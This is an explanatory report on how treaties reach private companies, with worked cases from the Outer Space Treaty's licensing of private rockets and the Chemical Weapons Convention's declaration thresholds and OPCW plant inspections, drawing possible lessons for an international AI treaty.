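# Precedents for treaties that bind companies alongside states

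## How a treaty reaches a private company

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments negotiate the text, sign it and, in most cases, then ratify it. A state that has accepted the treaty's duties this way is called a state party. Companies cannot become parties, but several treaties, and some looser arrangements between governments, strongly affect what they do. Chemical manufacturers report what they make and let international inspectors into their plants. Producers of ozone-destroying gases have had to keep within limits that governments agreed. Rough diamonds cross borders with a government certificate, and exporters of sensitive technology run internal systems to comply with the law. Mining firms hold contracts with an international body to explore parts of the deep seabed.

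Such regimes have become possible models for governing artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, raised the possibility of a new global body for the risks that AI poses to peace and security, and The Elders, a group of former politicians, called for a treaty to set up an international AI safety agency. Baker (2024) reviewed these calls in *International law and advanced AI*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, and pointed out that companies now build nearly all of the most powerful models, on privately made chips and in commercial data centres. A treaty on AI would therefore need some legal means of making these companies comply.

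### Why the duties fall on states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for making and keeping treaties. For the Convention's purposes, Article 2 defines a treaty as an agreement between states, and a party as a state that has consented to the treaty and for which it is in force. This excludes companies. It also excludes any state that has not consented, which matters a good deal when an industry is based in only a few countries.

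Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each party to a treaty must perform it in good faith, and under Article 27 it may not use its domestic law as an excuse for failing to. A government that has promised to ban a chemical therefore cannot excuse its failure by saying that its parliament never passed the ban. Unless the parties intend otherwise, the promise covers the state's whole territory, including private factories.

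To keep such a promise, a state usually needs implementing law, which is domestic law that turns the treaty duty into a duty on companies and people. In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no effect on private parties until Parliament legislates. In the United States, the Constitution makes treaties part of domestic law, and courts can apply some of them without a further statute. In both countries, though, a company that breaches the duty breaks national law and answers to national courts and regulators. Vázquez (2005), in *Direct vs. Indirect Obligations of Corporations Under International Law*, concludes that, as a strictly legal matter, managers need to concern themselves only with the domestic law of the countries where they operate.

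In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, adopted a set of articles that cover whether a state is responsible when a company does what a treaty forbids. The articles are not a treaty, but judges rely on them. The United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012) lists 154 instances, up to January 2010, in which international courts, tribunals and other bodies referred to them. Under the general rule in the Commission's commentary, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and of people acting under its direction, instigation or control. The conduct of private persons does not, as such, count as the state's conduct.

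A state may still have to answer for the effects of private conduct if it failed to take the necessary measures to prevent them. In the commentary's example, a host state is not responsible for the acts of private individuals who seize an embassy, but it is responsible if it did not take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. Similarly, if a firm secretly makes a banned substance, the firm's act is not the state's act, and the state's responsibility depends on whether it had a law against it and made a serious effort to enforce that law. How much effort is enough depends on the wording of the treaty. States can also promise more than the general rule requires, since the commentary allows for a "specific undertaking or guarantee" under which a state answers for private conduct for which it would otherwise not be responsible.

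### Four routes to the company

There are four ways for an international arrangement to get from governments to a firm.

1. Implementing law: under the 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials, each state party must make such bribery a crime and must also make companies liable for it, though not necessarily under criminal law.
2. Treaty law that applies to the firm directly: the European Union's treaties forbid companies to form price-fixing cartels, and the European Commission can fine them for it.
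3. A contract between the firm and an international body: a mining company that wants to explore the deep seabed signs one with the International Seabed Authority.
4. A voluntary or political commitment that firms sign or join: nine heads of state or government and nine companies put their names to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Treaties reach companies by far most often through national laws that implement them. Vázquez found only a handful of international rules that apply directly to private parties, chiefly those on war crimes, crimes against humanity and forced labour, and he treated the European Union as a regional exception. Some treaties bind only states even though their wording appears to place duties on companies. The Warsaw Convention of 1929, on international air travel, contains the words "a carrier shall be liable" for certain injuries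 to passengers. On Vázquez's analysis, it obliges states to have their courts apply that rule of liability, so only a state can violate it, and an airline owes the money under whatever national law gives the convention effect.

Legal theory allows states to agree to impose duties on companies directly, as Vázquez accepts. He thinks they seldom do so because they want to control compliance. When a treaty works through implementing law, each government keeps that control because it passes the law and decides how hard to enforce it. If an international body could enforce the rule against companies by itself, governments would lose that control, and he expects them to resist. Without such a body, he expects companies to disregard the rule. The history he was considering partly supports him. In August 2003 a UN human rights sub-commission approved a set of norms written as duties on businesses.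 Business groups objected strongly, and in April 2004 the parent commission declined to adopt them.

That episode concerned human rights duties, some of them very open-ended, including contributing to adequate housing and the highest attainable standard of health. A narrow technical duty, such as reporting a particular activity above a fixed size, would take much less discretion away from governments. Vázquez's argument is therefore a good explanation of why direct duties are rare, but a weaker reason to expect states to refuse a small, precise set of them.

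A treaty can also reach a company by more than one route. A private company with a seabed contract needs a sponsoring state, which vouches for it before the international body and must supervise it, so the company is bound by national law as well as by its contract. A voluntary promise can later become a condition of a licence.

### A worked case: private rockets

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 reaches companies through implementing law, and states make an unusually strong promise under it. Article VI (reprinted in United Nations, 2002) makes states parties "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private entity carries them out, and requires states to ensure that those activities conform to the treaty. Private activities require "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

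This is the kind of special undertaking that the International Law Commission's commentary allows for. Under the general rule, a state can disclaim a private company's act if its officials were diligent. On the natural reading of Article VI, that defence is not available for space activities, because the state has accepted responsibility for them in advance. Article VII also makes a state liable for damage if it launches an object, pays another to launch it, or if the launch used its territory or facility. If a private rocket from Florida came down on a farm in another state party, the claim under the treaty would be against the United States, which gives the government its own reason to watch its launch companies.

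In practice, an American launch company deals with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches. Under the U.S. Code's *Monitoring activities* section, a licensed company must let the Secretary of Transportation place an observer at its launch site and at the plants where its contractors build or assemble the vehicle. The observer may be a government employee or "another individual", so outside specialists can be used. The federal regulations in the eCFR's *Compliance and Enforcement* part extend this access to testing and training facilities.

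The same regulations let the FAA suspend or revoke a licence when a company has substantially failed to comply, or when public safety, national security or foreign policy requires it. Unless the agency specifies otherwise, the decision takes effect at once and stays in force while the company contests it. In an emergency the agency can stop a launch immediately.

The FAA can also seek civil penalties. In September 2024 the FAA (2024) proposed $633,009 in penalties against SpaceX, alleging that the company had not followed its licence requirements during two launches in 2023. In the notice for $283,009 of that sum, the FAA (2024) said it had told SpaceX in July 2023 that it would not approve a licence change involving RP-1, a rocket fuel, in the time available. The notice gave SpaceX 30 days to choose a response, such as an informal conference with an FAA attorney. These amounts are small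 for a company of SpaceX's size, and the power to suspend a licence is probably the more serious threat.

None of this detail comes from the treaty. Article VI sets no standard for adequate supervision, and the treaty does not establish an inspectorate or fines for companies. Its only right of entry is in Article XII, which lets representatives of other states parties visit stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. It gives no similar right to visit a rocket factory on Earth. The treaty also does not define the "appropriate" state, which leaves room for argument when a company has its headquarters in one country and launches from another.

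Each government therefore decides how strict to be and can later change its rules. The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* presents proposals to speed up commercial licensing. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that the FAA's proposals cover flight-abort requirements and the risks of reentry, and that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027. The United States can make all these changes without any change to Article VI.

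### Duty, access and penalty

"Binding" a company can mean any of three things: a legal duty; a right of entry, which lets outsiders see the company's premises, records or products; or a penalty for a breach, such as a fine, a cancelled licence or exclusion from a market. The American launch rules contain all three, although the outsiders act for the company's own government.

Many regimes combine duties, penalties and outside access to companies in different ways. A company that bribes a foreign official breaks national law and risks a fine or other sanction, but the anti-bribery convention gives no international inspector a right to inspect its accounts. Trade restrictions can penalize a company that has no duty under the regime. If member states refuse to trade with states outside the regime, an exporter in one of those states loses customers. Voluntary commitments can offer access without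 either a duty or a penalty. In the Paris Declaration, developers undertake to support testing by independent evaluators (outside bodies that test a model or audit a developer's safeguards) "where appropriate". The French group CeSIA objected that the text lacks enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*.

A duty with no access and no penalty is the weakest arrangement, since breaches are hard to detect and the company loses little if one is found. It still has some value because the law generally does not allow punishment under rules made after the act, so a duty that exists today lets a later tribunal punish today's conduct. Vázquez cites the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which could try people for acts that predated the tribunals because those acts were already prohibited. This helps somewhat with grave crimes but much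 less with preventing accidents, for which access matters more.

When a state breaches a treaty, the other parties have claims against the state. The company faces no penalty until its own government imposes one, through a fine or a change in its licence, and the government may choose not to.

### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The usual American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their Chinese competitors include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The definition is relative, so which companies qualify changes as the technology does. Even a large company is not a frontier developer if it only builds products on someone else's model.

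A treaty would need a stricter definition. Baker expects that any regime for AI development would need a threshold of size or expected capability to exclude small systems, and a way to update that threshold. One possible measure of size is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

The small number of companies makes some of the work easier, since an international body would have few firms to deal with and a handful of governments could reach most of them through implementing laws. Baker similarly argues that, because the industry is concentrated in a few countries, a small group of states could agree faster than the whole world. But he adds that harm from AI would not stay inside those countries, and that people elsewhere would have had no voice in the rules.

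Concentration also makes the home states hard to replace. If the United States or China stayed out of a treaty, the other parties could not bind its developers through their own government. They could still act on what happens in their own territory, such as a foreign developer's use of a rented data centre or its sales to their citizens. This would give them leverage over the developer, but it would not let them supervise a laboratory in California or Hangzhou.

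Even a home state that joins the treaty may be reluctant to supervise its companies. Vázquez doubted that governments are eager to burden their own corporations for the benefit of people in other countries unless international law requires it. Governments are probably more tempted to go easy on frontier AI companies than on those in most industries, because they see the same few companies as sources of economic growth and military advantage. Placing treaty duties directly on companies would not remove the problem. Baker expects that states would still do most of the enforcement.

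## Which chemical plants must report, and what they declare

Like the Outer Space Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies to companies through the laws states pass to implement it, but it sets out in far more detail what governments must find out from them. States began signing it in Paris in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, to check that states comply. The OPCW (2025) counted 193 states parties at the end of 2024.

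No state party may make, keep or use chemical weapons, and each must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do so. Each must also have a national authority, the government office that collects reports from companies and deals with the OPCW. The authority uses those reports to prepare declarations, the formal accounts of chemicals and facilities that the Convention requires.

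### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in the OPCW's current text, counts every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) as a chemical weapon, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. This rule is called the general purpose criterion.

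Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended use. Water companies can lawfully disinfect with chlorine and factories can make plastics from it, but chlorine that an army puts into shells is a chemical weapon, even though it appears on none of the Convention's lists. The rule also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

Intention is hard to inspect, though. The condition about quantity helps a little, since a defence laboratory can explain a few grams of the nerve agent sarin as material for testing gas masks, but not several tonnes. To check a whole industry, outsiders need something they can count, so the Convention uses three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a set of production thresholds to determine which plants must report. These do not limit the ban, because under the Convention the schedules "do not constitute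 a definition of chemical weapons".

### Schedules and thresholds

Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been weapons, or could easily become weapons, and have little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and ricin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total at any time, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. One example is thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including hydrogen cyanide and phosgene, a choking gas that armies used in the First World War.

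Many entries in the schedules describe a family of related molecules, so the schedules cover far more chemicals than they have entries. By the end of 2023 states had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the OPCW's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024).

A plant that makes none of these may still have to report as an "other chemical production facility". This class covers large producers of discrete organic chemicals, which are roughly distinct carbon compounds, excluding some such as carbon dioxide. According to the American *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the aim is to identify facilities capable of producing warfare agents or precursors. A lower threshold applies to chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, presumably because so many warfare agents contain these elements. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, and mustard gas contains sulphur. Plants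 that make only hydrocarbons or explosives are exempt. A plant that makes only chlorine is also exempt, because chlorine contains no carbon.

| Class of chemical | Site must declare | Site open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Any production, except under 100 g a year in research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories | Every declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year |
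| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes a year | Over 200 tonnes a year |
| Discrete organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes a year in total | Over 200 tonnes a year in total |
| One discrete organic chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes a year at one plant | Over 200 tonnes a year at one plant |

The Schedule 2 threshold is one kilogram for BZ, an incapacitating agent, 100 kilograms for the other toxic chemicals, and one tonne for precursors. Firms must report any site that produced, processed or consumed more than the threshold amount in any of the previous three years. For Schedule 3, only sites that produce the chemical must declare, based on the previous year's output and plans for the next year.

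The Convention's reporting thresholds depend on a chemical's commercial use as well as its danger. Phosgene is far more dangerous than most industrial chemicals, yet a plant can make 29 tonnes of it a year without having to declare it. A limit of a few kilograms would cover more of the plants that a weapons programme could use, but would also require many more reports from ordinary manufacturers.

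### A firm that makes triethanolamine

Triethanolamine is used in cosmetics and detergents, and the Stimson Center describes it as commonly traded. It is listed in Schedule 3 because it can also be used to make a nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent.

A firm that makes 150 tonnes a year is above the declaration threshold and below the inspection threshold. Its declaration gives the site's name and location, the owner or operator, the plant's main activities, the chemical and the purpose of production. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) has three codes for the purpose: immediate use in the same process, storage for later use on the site, and transfer to other industry. The declaration gives the tonnage only as a range, here 30 to 200 tonnes.

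If the firm expands to 250 tonnes, it declares the range from 200 to 1,000 tonnes, and the OPCW may choose its site for a routine inspection. These inspections check the declaration and do not require any suspicion of wrongdoing. The OPCW chooses sites partly at random, and a country with 100 declared sites in Schedule 3 and the "other" class combined can receive at most eight of these inspections a year. For many firms, the main effect of crossing 200 tonnes is therefore that they may be inspected.

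Planned output counts as well as past output, so the firm can become open to inspection before it has made any of the extra 100 tonnes. If it adds a declarable activity after its government has sent in the plans for the year, the government must report the addition at least five days before work begins. The declaration gives output only in wide ranges, however, so further growth from 250 to 900 tonnes would not change it.

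If the firm exports 100 tonnes of a mixture that is 40% triethanolamine, 40 tonnes count towards the national export figures. A mixture with 30% or less needs no declaration, so a trader could export 1,000 tonnes of a 30% mixture, containing 300 tonnes of triethanolamine, without the OPCW receiving any figure for it. Before the firm sells to a buyer in a state outside the Convention, its government must obtain a certificate from the buyer's government that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred again.

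### From the company to The Hague

The firm reports to its national authority rather than directly to the OPCW. If it were British, it would enter its figures in a secure online database run by the national authority in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The authority compiles the figures and sends them to the OPCW through an encrypted exchange system. The Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply the information the government requests and to give OPCW inspectors access. About 350 organisations provide data each year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

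In the firm's case, plans for Schedule 2 and 3 sites must reach the OPCW at least 60 days before the year begins, and figures for past activity must arrive within 90 days after the year they cover. The UK sent its plans for 2026 on 23 September 2025, more than five weeks early, and its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025, about two weeks early. Plans for Schedule 1 facilities are due earlier, at least 90 days before the year begins. Anyone in the UK who wants to make, hold or use a Schedule 1 chemical also generally needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2025, and only two of them were allowed to produce.

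In Britain in 2025, one organisation made a declaration for Schedule 1, nine for Schedule 2, none for Schedule 3 and 66 for discrete organic chemicals. A triethanolamine plant would therefore now be the only one making a Schedule 3 declaration. In 1998, 14 organisations made declarations for Schedule 3 and 153 for discrete organic chemicals. Most of the organisations that reported in 2025 supplied figures on smaller quantities, and there were 253 of these.

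Those smaller quantities matter because each state must also declare national totals, including how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it traded with each other country. The threshold for these totals applies to the country as a whole. If 20 traders each import two tonnes of the same Schedule 3 chemical, the country must report 40 tonnes, so its government needs data on even the small traders. The OPCW lets each government decide how to collect this data, and the UK asks for Schedule 2 and 3 figures with no minimum quantity. As a result, several hundred British organisations have paperwork to do, although the treaty requires detailed declarations from fewer than 80.

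### Late returns and mismatched figures

Many governments file their declarations late. Declarations on activity in 2025 were due on 31 March 2026. By then, 72 of the 193 states parties had filed, 66 with declarable activities and six with nil returns, according to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Denmark, Ireland and Singapore were among those that missed the deadline, although Ireland and Singapore had warned the OPCW of difficulties.

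The total grows as late returns come in. By the end of March 2026, 101 states had filed for activity in 2024. Of these, 90 had something to declare (69 filed on time and 21 late) and 11 submitted nil returns. Some late states narrowly missed the deadline, including Belgium, which was one day late. Kuwait, which had a Schedule 2 site to declare, was almost a year late. The OPCW figures do not show how many of the remaining 92 states had anything to report. Many have little chemical industry, so 101 out of 193 probably understates the share of world production the system covers.

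States have a better record of declaring the more sensitive plants on time. Only 37 states, including China, Germany, India, Russia and the United States, declared planned activity at Schedule 2 or 3 sites for 2026, and two of them were late.

When a declaration has gaps, the OPCW asks the government in writing to respond within 90 days. If the gaps prevent it from telling whether a site is open to inspection, it sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council, a committee of 41 states parties, after 90 days. This puts some diplomatic pressure on the government, but none directly on the company.

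A declaration submitted on time can still be false. The OPCW can find some errors without a site visit, because the exporting and importing governments should both report the same shipment. Each year it compares their figures, and if these differ by more than the declaration threshold for that chemical, it sends both governments a letter.

The OPCW handbook gives an invented example involving triethanolamine. One state declares that it exported 20 tonnes to a second state, which declares that it imported 100 tonnes. The 80-tonne gap is well above the 30-tonne threshold. Each national authority then checks its own entries, compares them with customs and licensing records, checks again with the companies and, if necessary, consults the other government.

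Mismatches between two states' declarations usually have ordinary explanations. A clerk confuses dimethyl phosphite with diethyl phosphite, which produces two false mismatches from one delivery. A ship leaves in December and arrives in January, so the two states count the cargo in different years. Some governments cannot lawfully share the details because they are commercially confidential. The OPCW (2025) reported that officials from 16 countries met in 2024 to compare how they resolve such cases.

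This check takes little effort and can reveal a trader the national authority did not know about. But it works only for goods that cross a border, and only if at least one of the two governments reports them, so it cannot detect a plant that secretly makes a chemical and uses it in the same country.

Syria is the clearest example of the risk in relying on a state's own account. The OPCW spent more than 11 years asking about gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's first declaration and has consistently reported that it was neither accurate nor complete (OPCW, 2026). That declaration concerned a government's weapons programme. A private firm has less reason to lie, because it could lose its licence, and fewer means of hiding. But the OPCW receives company data only through governments, so a government could protect a firm by leaving it out.

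### Changing the lists

The Convention has two procedures for changes. An ordinary amendment needs the votes of a majority of all states parties with none against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Technical and administrative changes to the annexes, including any change to the schedules, follow a simpler course under Article XV:

1. A state party sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to assess its consequences.
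2. The Executive Council has 90 days to recommend acceptance or rejection.
3. If the Council recommends acceptance and no state party objects within 90 days, the change is approved. A single objection sends the decision to the annual conference of all states parties, where a two-thirds vote is enough if consensus fails.
4. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces its approval.

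Parliaments don't have to ratify the change, though a state may need to update its own law. Even without an objection, the process can take about a year. States can also use it to change the production thresholds, provided the change is technical or administrative. In 1999 they used it to remove the 30-day notice period for sending tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a Schedule 1 toxin, for medical diagnosis.

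The schedules stayed the same for more than two decades. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. In 2019 the states parties added three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1. Two of the families and the single chemical are Novichok agents, and the third family consists of toxic compounds called carbamates. The additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

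The procedure took perhaps a year of that. Most of the delay came earlier, when the agents existed but no government had secured their addition to the list. The general purpose criterion limited the damage, since it made using a Novichok as a weapon illegal throughout. But until 2020 the Convention contained no specific duty to declare these agents or to accept inspection of the facilities that made them. An AI treaty with a training compute threshold would need faster revision, and a broad rule that still applied when the threshold was out of date.

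## How international inspectors enter a private chemical plant

Before the Chemical Weapons Convention, arms control treaties rarely brought foreign inspectors to factories. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty as one exception. Under that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and each could keep up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years.

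Soviet inspectors lived near a plant in Magna, Utah, where the private company Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. American inspectors lived beside a state-owned plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, which had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted missile with a similar first stage. Inspectors at both plants watched the exits day and night and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no general right to walk through the workshops.

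Inspectors can monitor a missile plant by watching its gates, because a missile stage is several metres long and has to leave by road or rail, but a tonne of a nerve agent precursor fits into about five ordinary drums. There are also far more chemical plants than missile plants, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that inspectors would need to be able to visit any one of tens of thousands worldwide. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore relies on short visits to some of the plants that states declare. Even so, Thakur and Haru (2006), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe its monitoring as reaching into the private sector to a depth "neither contemplated before nor emulated since".

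### How the OPCW chooses a site

Every Schedule 2 site above the inspection threshold receives an initial inspection within a year of first declaring its activity. After that, the OPCW decides how often to return based on the risk, which depends on how toxic the chemicals are, how much the site stores and can produce, and how easily someone could convert it to make weapons. For Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities, software picks sites at random, with weights for geographical spread and for what the OPCW knows about each site. In the UK, Schedule 2 sites have had an inspection every three to four years on average.

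The Convention also limits how many inspections a country has to accept. For Schedule 3 and other plants together, the yearly maximum is three plus 5% of the country's declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 declared sites has to accept up to eight inspections a year. For a country with 500, the formula gives 28, so the limit of 20 applies.

This cap favours countries with large industries. If each inspection went to a different site, the OPCW could inspect 8% of the smaller country's sites in a year, but only 4% of the larger country's. Visiting all 500 sites in the larger country would take at least 25 years. The cap stops rising once a country has 340 sites, so the country can then add plants without having to accept any more inspections.

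In practice, the budget may limit inspections before the caps do. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, according to *Agenda Item 13* (2025), a statement by the Indian delegation to the OPCW. The plan was for 210 in 2026, a cut of about 13%, and 241 again in 2027. The budget was meant to stay level in cash terms, so inflation would reduce what it could buy. In another statement, the Indian delegation argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections in 2026 within the same budget limit.

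### From the telephone call to the plant tour

Suppose the software picks a British site that makes 250 tonnes of triethanolamine a year, which is above the Schedule 3 inspection threshold. The OPCW must notify the British government at least 120 hours before its team reaches the site. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a UK government guide for firms, the national authority telephones the company as soon as it gets the notice, then confirms the details in writing.

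| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other chemical production facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before arrival at the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Longest inspection, unless both sides agree to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Declarations that inspectors check in the UK | Previous three years | Previous year | Previous year |
| Routine inspections of one site | At most two a year | At most two a year | At most two a year |
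| Written agreement on inspecting the site | Usual | Only if the state asks | Only if the state asks |

Schedule 1 facilities get the least warning. The OPCW has to give only 24 hours' notice before its team arrives in the country, and the inspections have no time limit. For a Schedule 2 site, a written facility agreement covers matters such as which areas inspectors may enter and how they take samples. This agreement is between the state and the OPCW, so the company is not a party to it.

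The team usually has two to four inspectors, all full-time OPCW staff. Under the *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a state can reject a proposed inspector without giving a reason, but it cannot remove anyone from a team once it has received notice of that team's inspection.

At the airport, British officials check the inspectors' United Nations passports, their written mandate and their sealed bags of equipment. The team must be able to reach the plant within 12 hours. Two officials from the national authority and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down normally escort the team.

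A company representative then gives a briefing, which is limited to three hours and usually takes about one. The inspectors need the briefing because the declaration contains little about how the plant works. They may tour the site before agreeing on a plan with the company and the officials.

During the physical inspection, inspectors visit the declared plant, its control room, stores and waste treatment area, and often also disused buildings, laboratories and the first-aid room. Safety arrangements can help show what a plant makes, since one that produces an ordinary detergent ingredient has little need for nerve agent antidotes or the air filtration that a highly toxic product would require.

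Inspectors choose what to look at, but they may not operate any equipment. If they want to see a valve opened or a stock count done, they ask the staff to do it. Staff or officials also take any photographs. The inspectors can interview employees, with government representatives present, and the government may object to a question as irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to the government in writing, and the team can record any refusal in its report.

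Inspectors' access to the rest of the site depends on the type of plant. At a Schedule 3 plant, they may go beyond the declared plant to clear up an ambiguity only as far as they and the government agree. At a Schedule 2 site, the government must grant access, subject to the facility agreement. If there is no such agreement, the rules of managed access apply, which let the site protect its secrets while inspectors still carry out their checks.

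### Checking the books

Inspectors do much of their work at a desk, comparing the declaration with production logs, invoices, delivery notes and stock counts. They try to account for all of the chemical, a calculation called a mass balance. In the British example, suppose the firm began the year with 20 tonnes of triethanolamine in its tanks, made 250, sold 240 and lost 5 as waste. It should have 25 tonnes left. If the tanks held only 10, the firm would have to explain where the other 15 had gone.

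The declaration gives Schedule 3 output only as a range, so a visit can produce much more exact information. But inspectors have a weaker right to records at a Schedule 3 site than at a Schedule 2 site. The OPCW's text of the Convention requires a Schedule 2 site to provide records, as appropriate, to show that nobody has diverted the chemical. At a Schedule 3 or other plant, inspectors may see records if they and the government agree that it would help. The British national authority goes further than this minimum and expects firms to have all the relevant records ready.

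Inspectors can also test for chemicals that the site has not declared. Site staff normally take the samples while inspectors watch, and the government may keep a duplicate. The team analyses the samples on site if possible. The Convention's text requires sampling at Schedule 2 sites and makes it optional at the others, but according to the UK guide the OPCW takes samples only occasionally, mostly at Schedule 2 sites. If samples go to outside laboratories, at least two must analyse them. For Schedule 3 and other plants, the government must consent before any sample is sent to an outside laboratory.

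### Findings and consequences

Within 24 hours of finishing the inspection, the team gives the company and the government its preliminary findings in writing. A government representative countersigns them to acknowledge the contents. The inspectors must complete a confidential final report within 10 days. It must reach the OPCW's Director-General, with any comments from the government, within 30 days.

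The OPCW grades the problems that inspectors find. The mildest grade covers small errors, such as an outdated owner's name or the wrong number of plants, which are common and which the firm corrects in its next declaration. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a plant missing from the declaration or a badly wrong production figure. The firm and its government must then correct and resubmit the declaration. According to the UK guide, the number of these more serious issues is relatively low.

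An "uncertainty" is the most serious grade. It means the team could not rule out diversion of chemicals or Schedule 1 production at the site, because records were missing or the site did not allow enough access. The OPCW first asks the government to resolve it. If the government can't, the Director-General must inform the Executive Council. Uncertainties are very rare, and they raise doubts about the whole country's compliance.

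In Britain the company could also face prosecution under the Chemical Weapons Act for failing to keep adequate records or to give inspectors enough access.

### What a firm may hide, and what it must show instead

A chemical company's process can be worth more than its plant, and the inspectors may come from countries where its competitors are based. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment found that trade secrets were the American industry's main worry about inspections. It also concluded that firms could manage the risk by preparing, and that inspections might add only slightly to the espionage they already faced.

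Managed access is the main protection. Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out examples of what a site may do:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover equipment or displays
- log off computers
- limit sample analysis to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings, at random or as they choose, in place of seeing them all
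- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

These rules are for challenge inspections, but the UK guide offers British firms most of the same measures in routine ones.

The state must then make every reasonable effort to show that anything the site has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. A firm with a secret catalyst could cover the reactor's control screen and let the team sample the product for scheduled chemicals. The inspectors would get the information they needed about weapons while learning very little about the catalyst. The UK guide advises firms to use these measures sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests.

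Under the Convention's Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and inspectors must not record unrelated things they happen to see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, and the general duty not to disclose confidential information has no end date. In Britain, officials check before the inspection team leaves that it has wiped its computers and is not taking any documents without the site's consent.

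The protection of companies' secrets has gaps. The OPCW routinely passes the declarations it receives to other states parties, which must protect them according to their classification. If an OPCW employee leaks a secret, the Director-General can discipline that person and, in a serious case, waive their immunity from prosecution. But the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for the breach, so the company cannot recover its losses from the organisation. American firms foresaw this problem, and the Office of Technology Assessment reported that they wanted a simple procedure for paying just claims.

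### Consent, warrants and refusals in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals from unreasonable searches. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that firms might sue to keep foreign inspectors out unless Congress settled the question. Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998. According to the *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, the Act authorises the government to require declarations and access for inspectors.

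The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, leads and hosts inspections of the commercial facilities it regulates under 15 C.F.R. Part 716, and escorts the inspectors. Under the Act, the government first asks the company for consent. If the company refuses a routine inspection, officials can apply for an administrative warrant. A judge can generally issue this kind of warrant without evidence of a crime if officials chose the site under a reasonable, neutral scheme. The OPCW's selection rules fit that test fairly well.

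A challenge inspection is harder to reconcile with constitutional limits on searches. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal warrant, under the Department of Commerce's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)* (2023). A judge grants one only on probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that a search will find evidence of an offence. An accusation from a foreign government might not be enough. The Convention partly allows for this problem by requiring a state to give the greatest degree of access it can while taking account of its constitutional duties on searches.

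Refusing or obstructing an inspection that the Act authorises is an offence. The Act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for a violation, and anyone who knowingly commits one can go to prison for up to a year.

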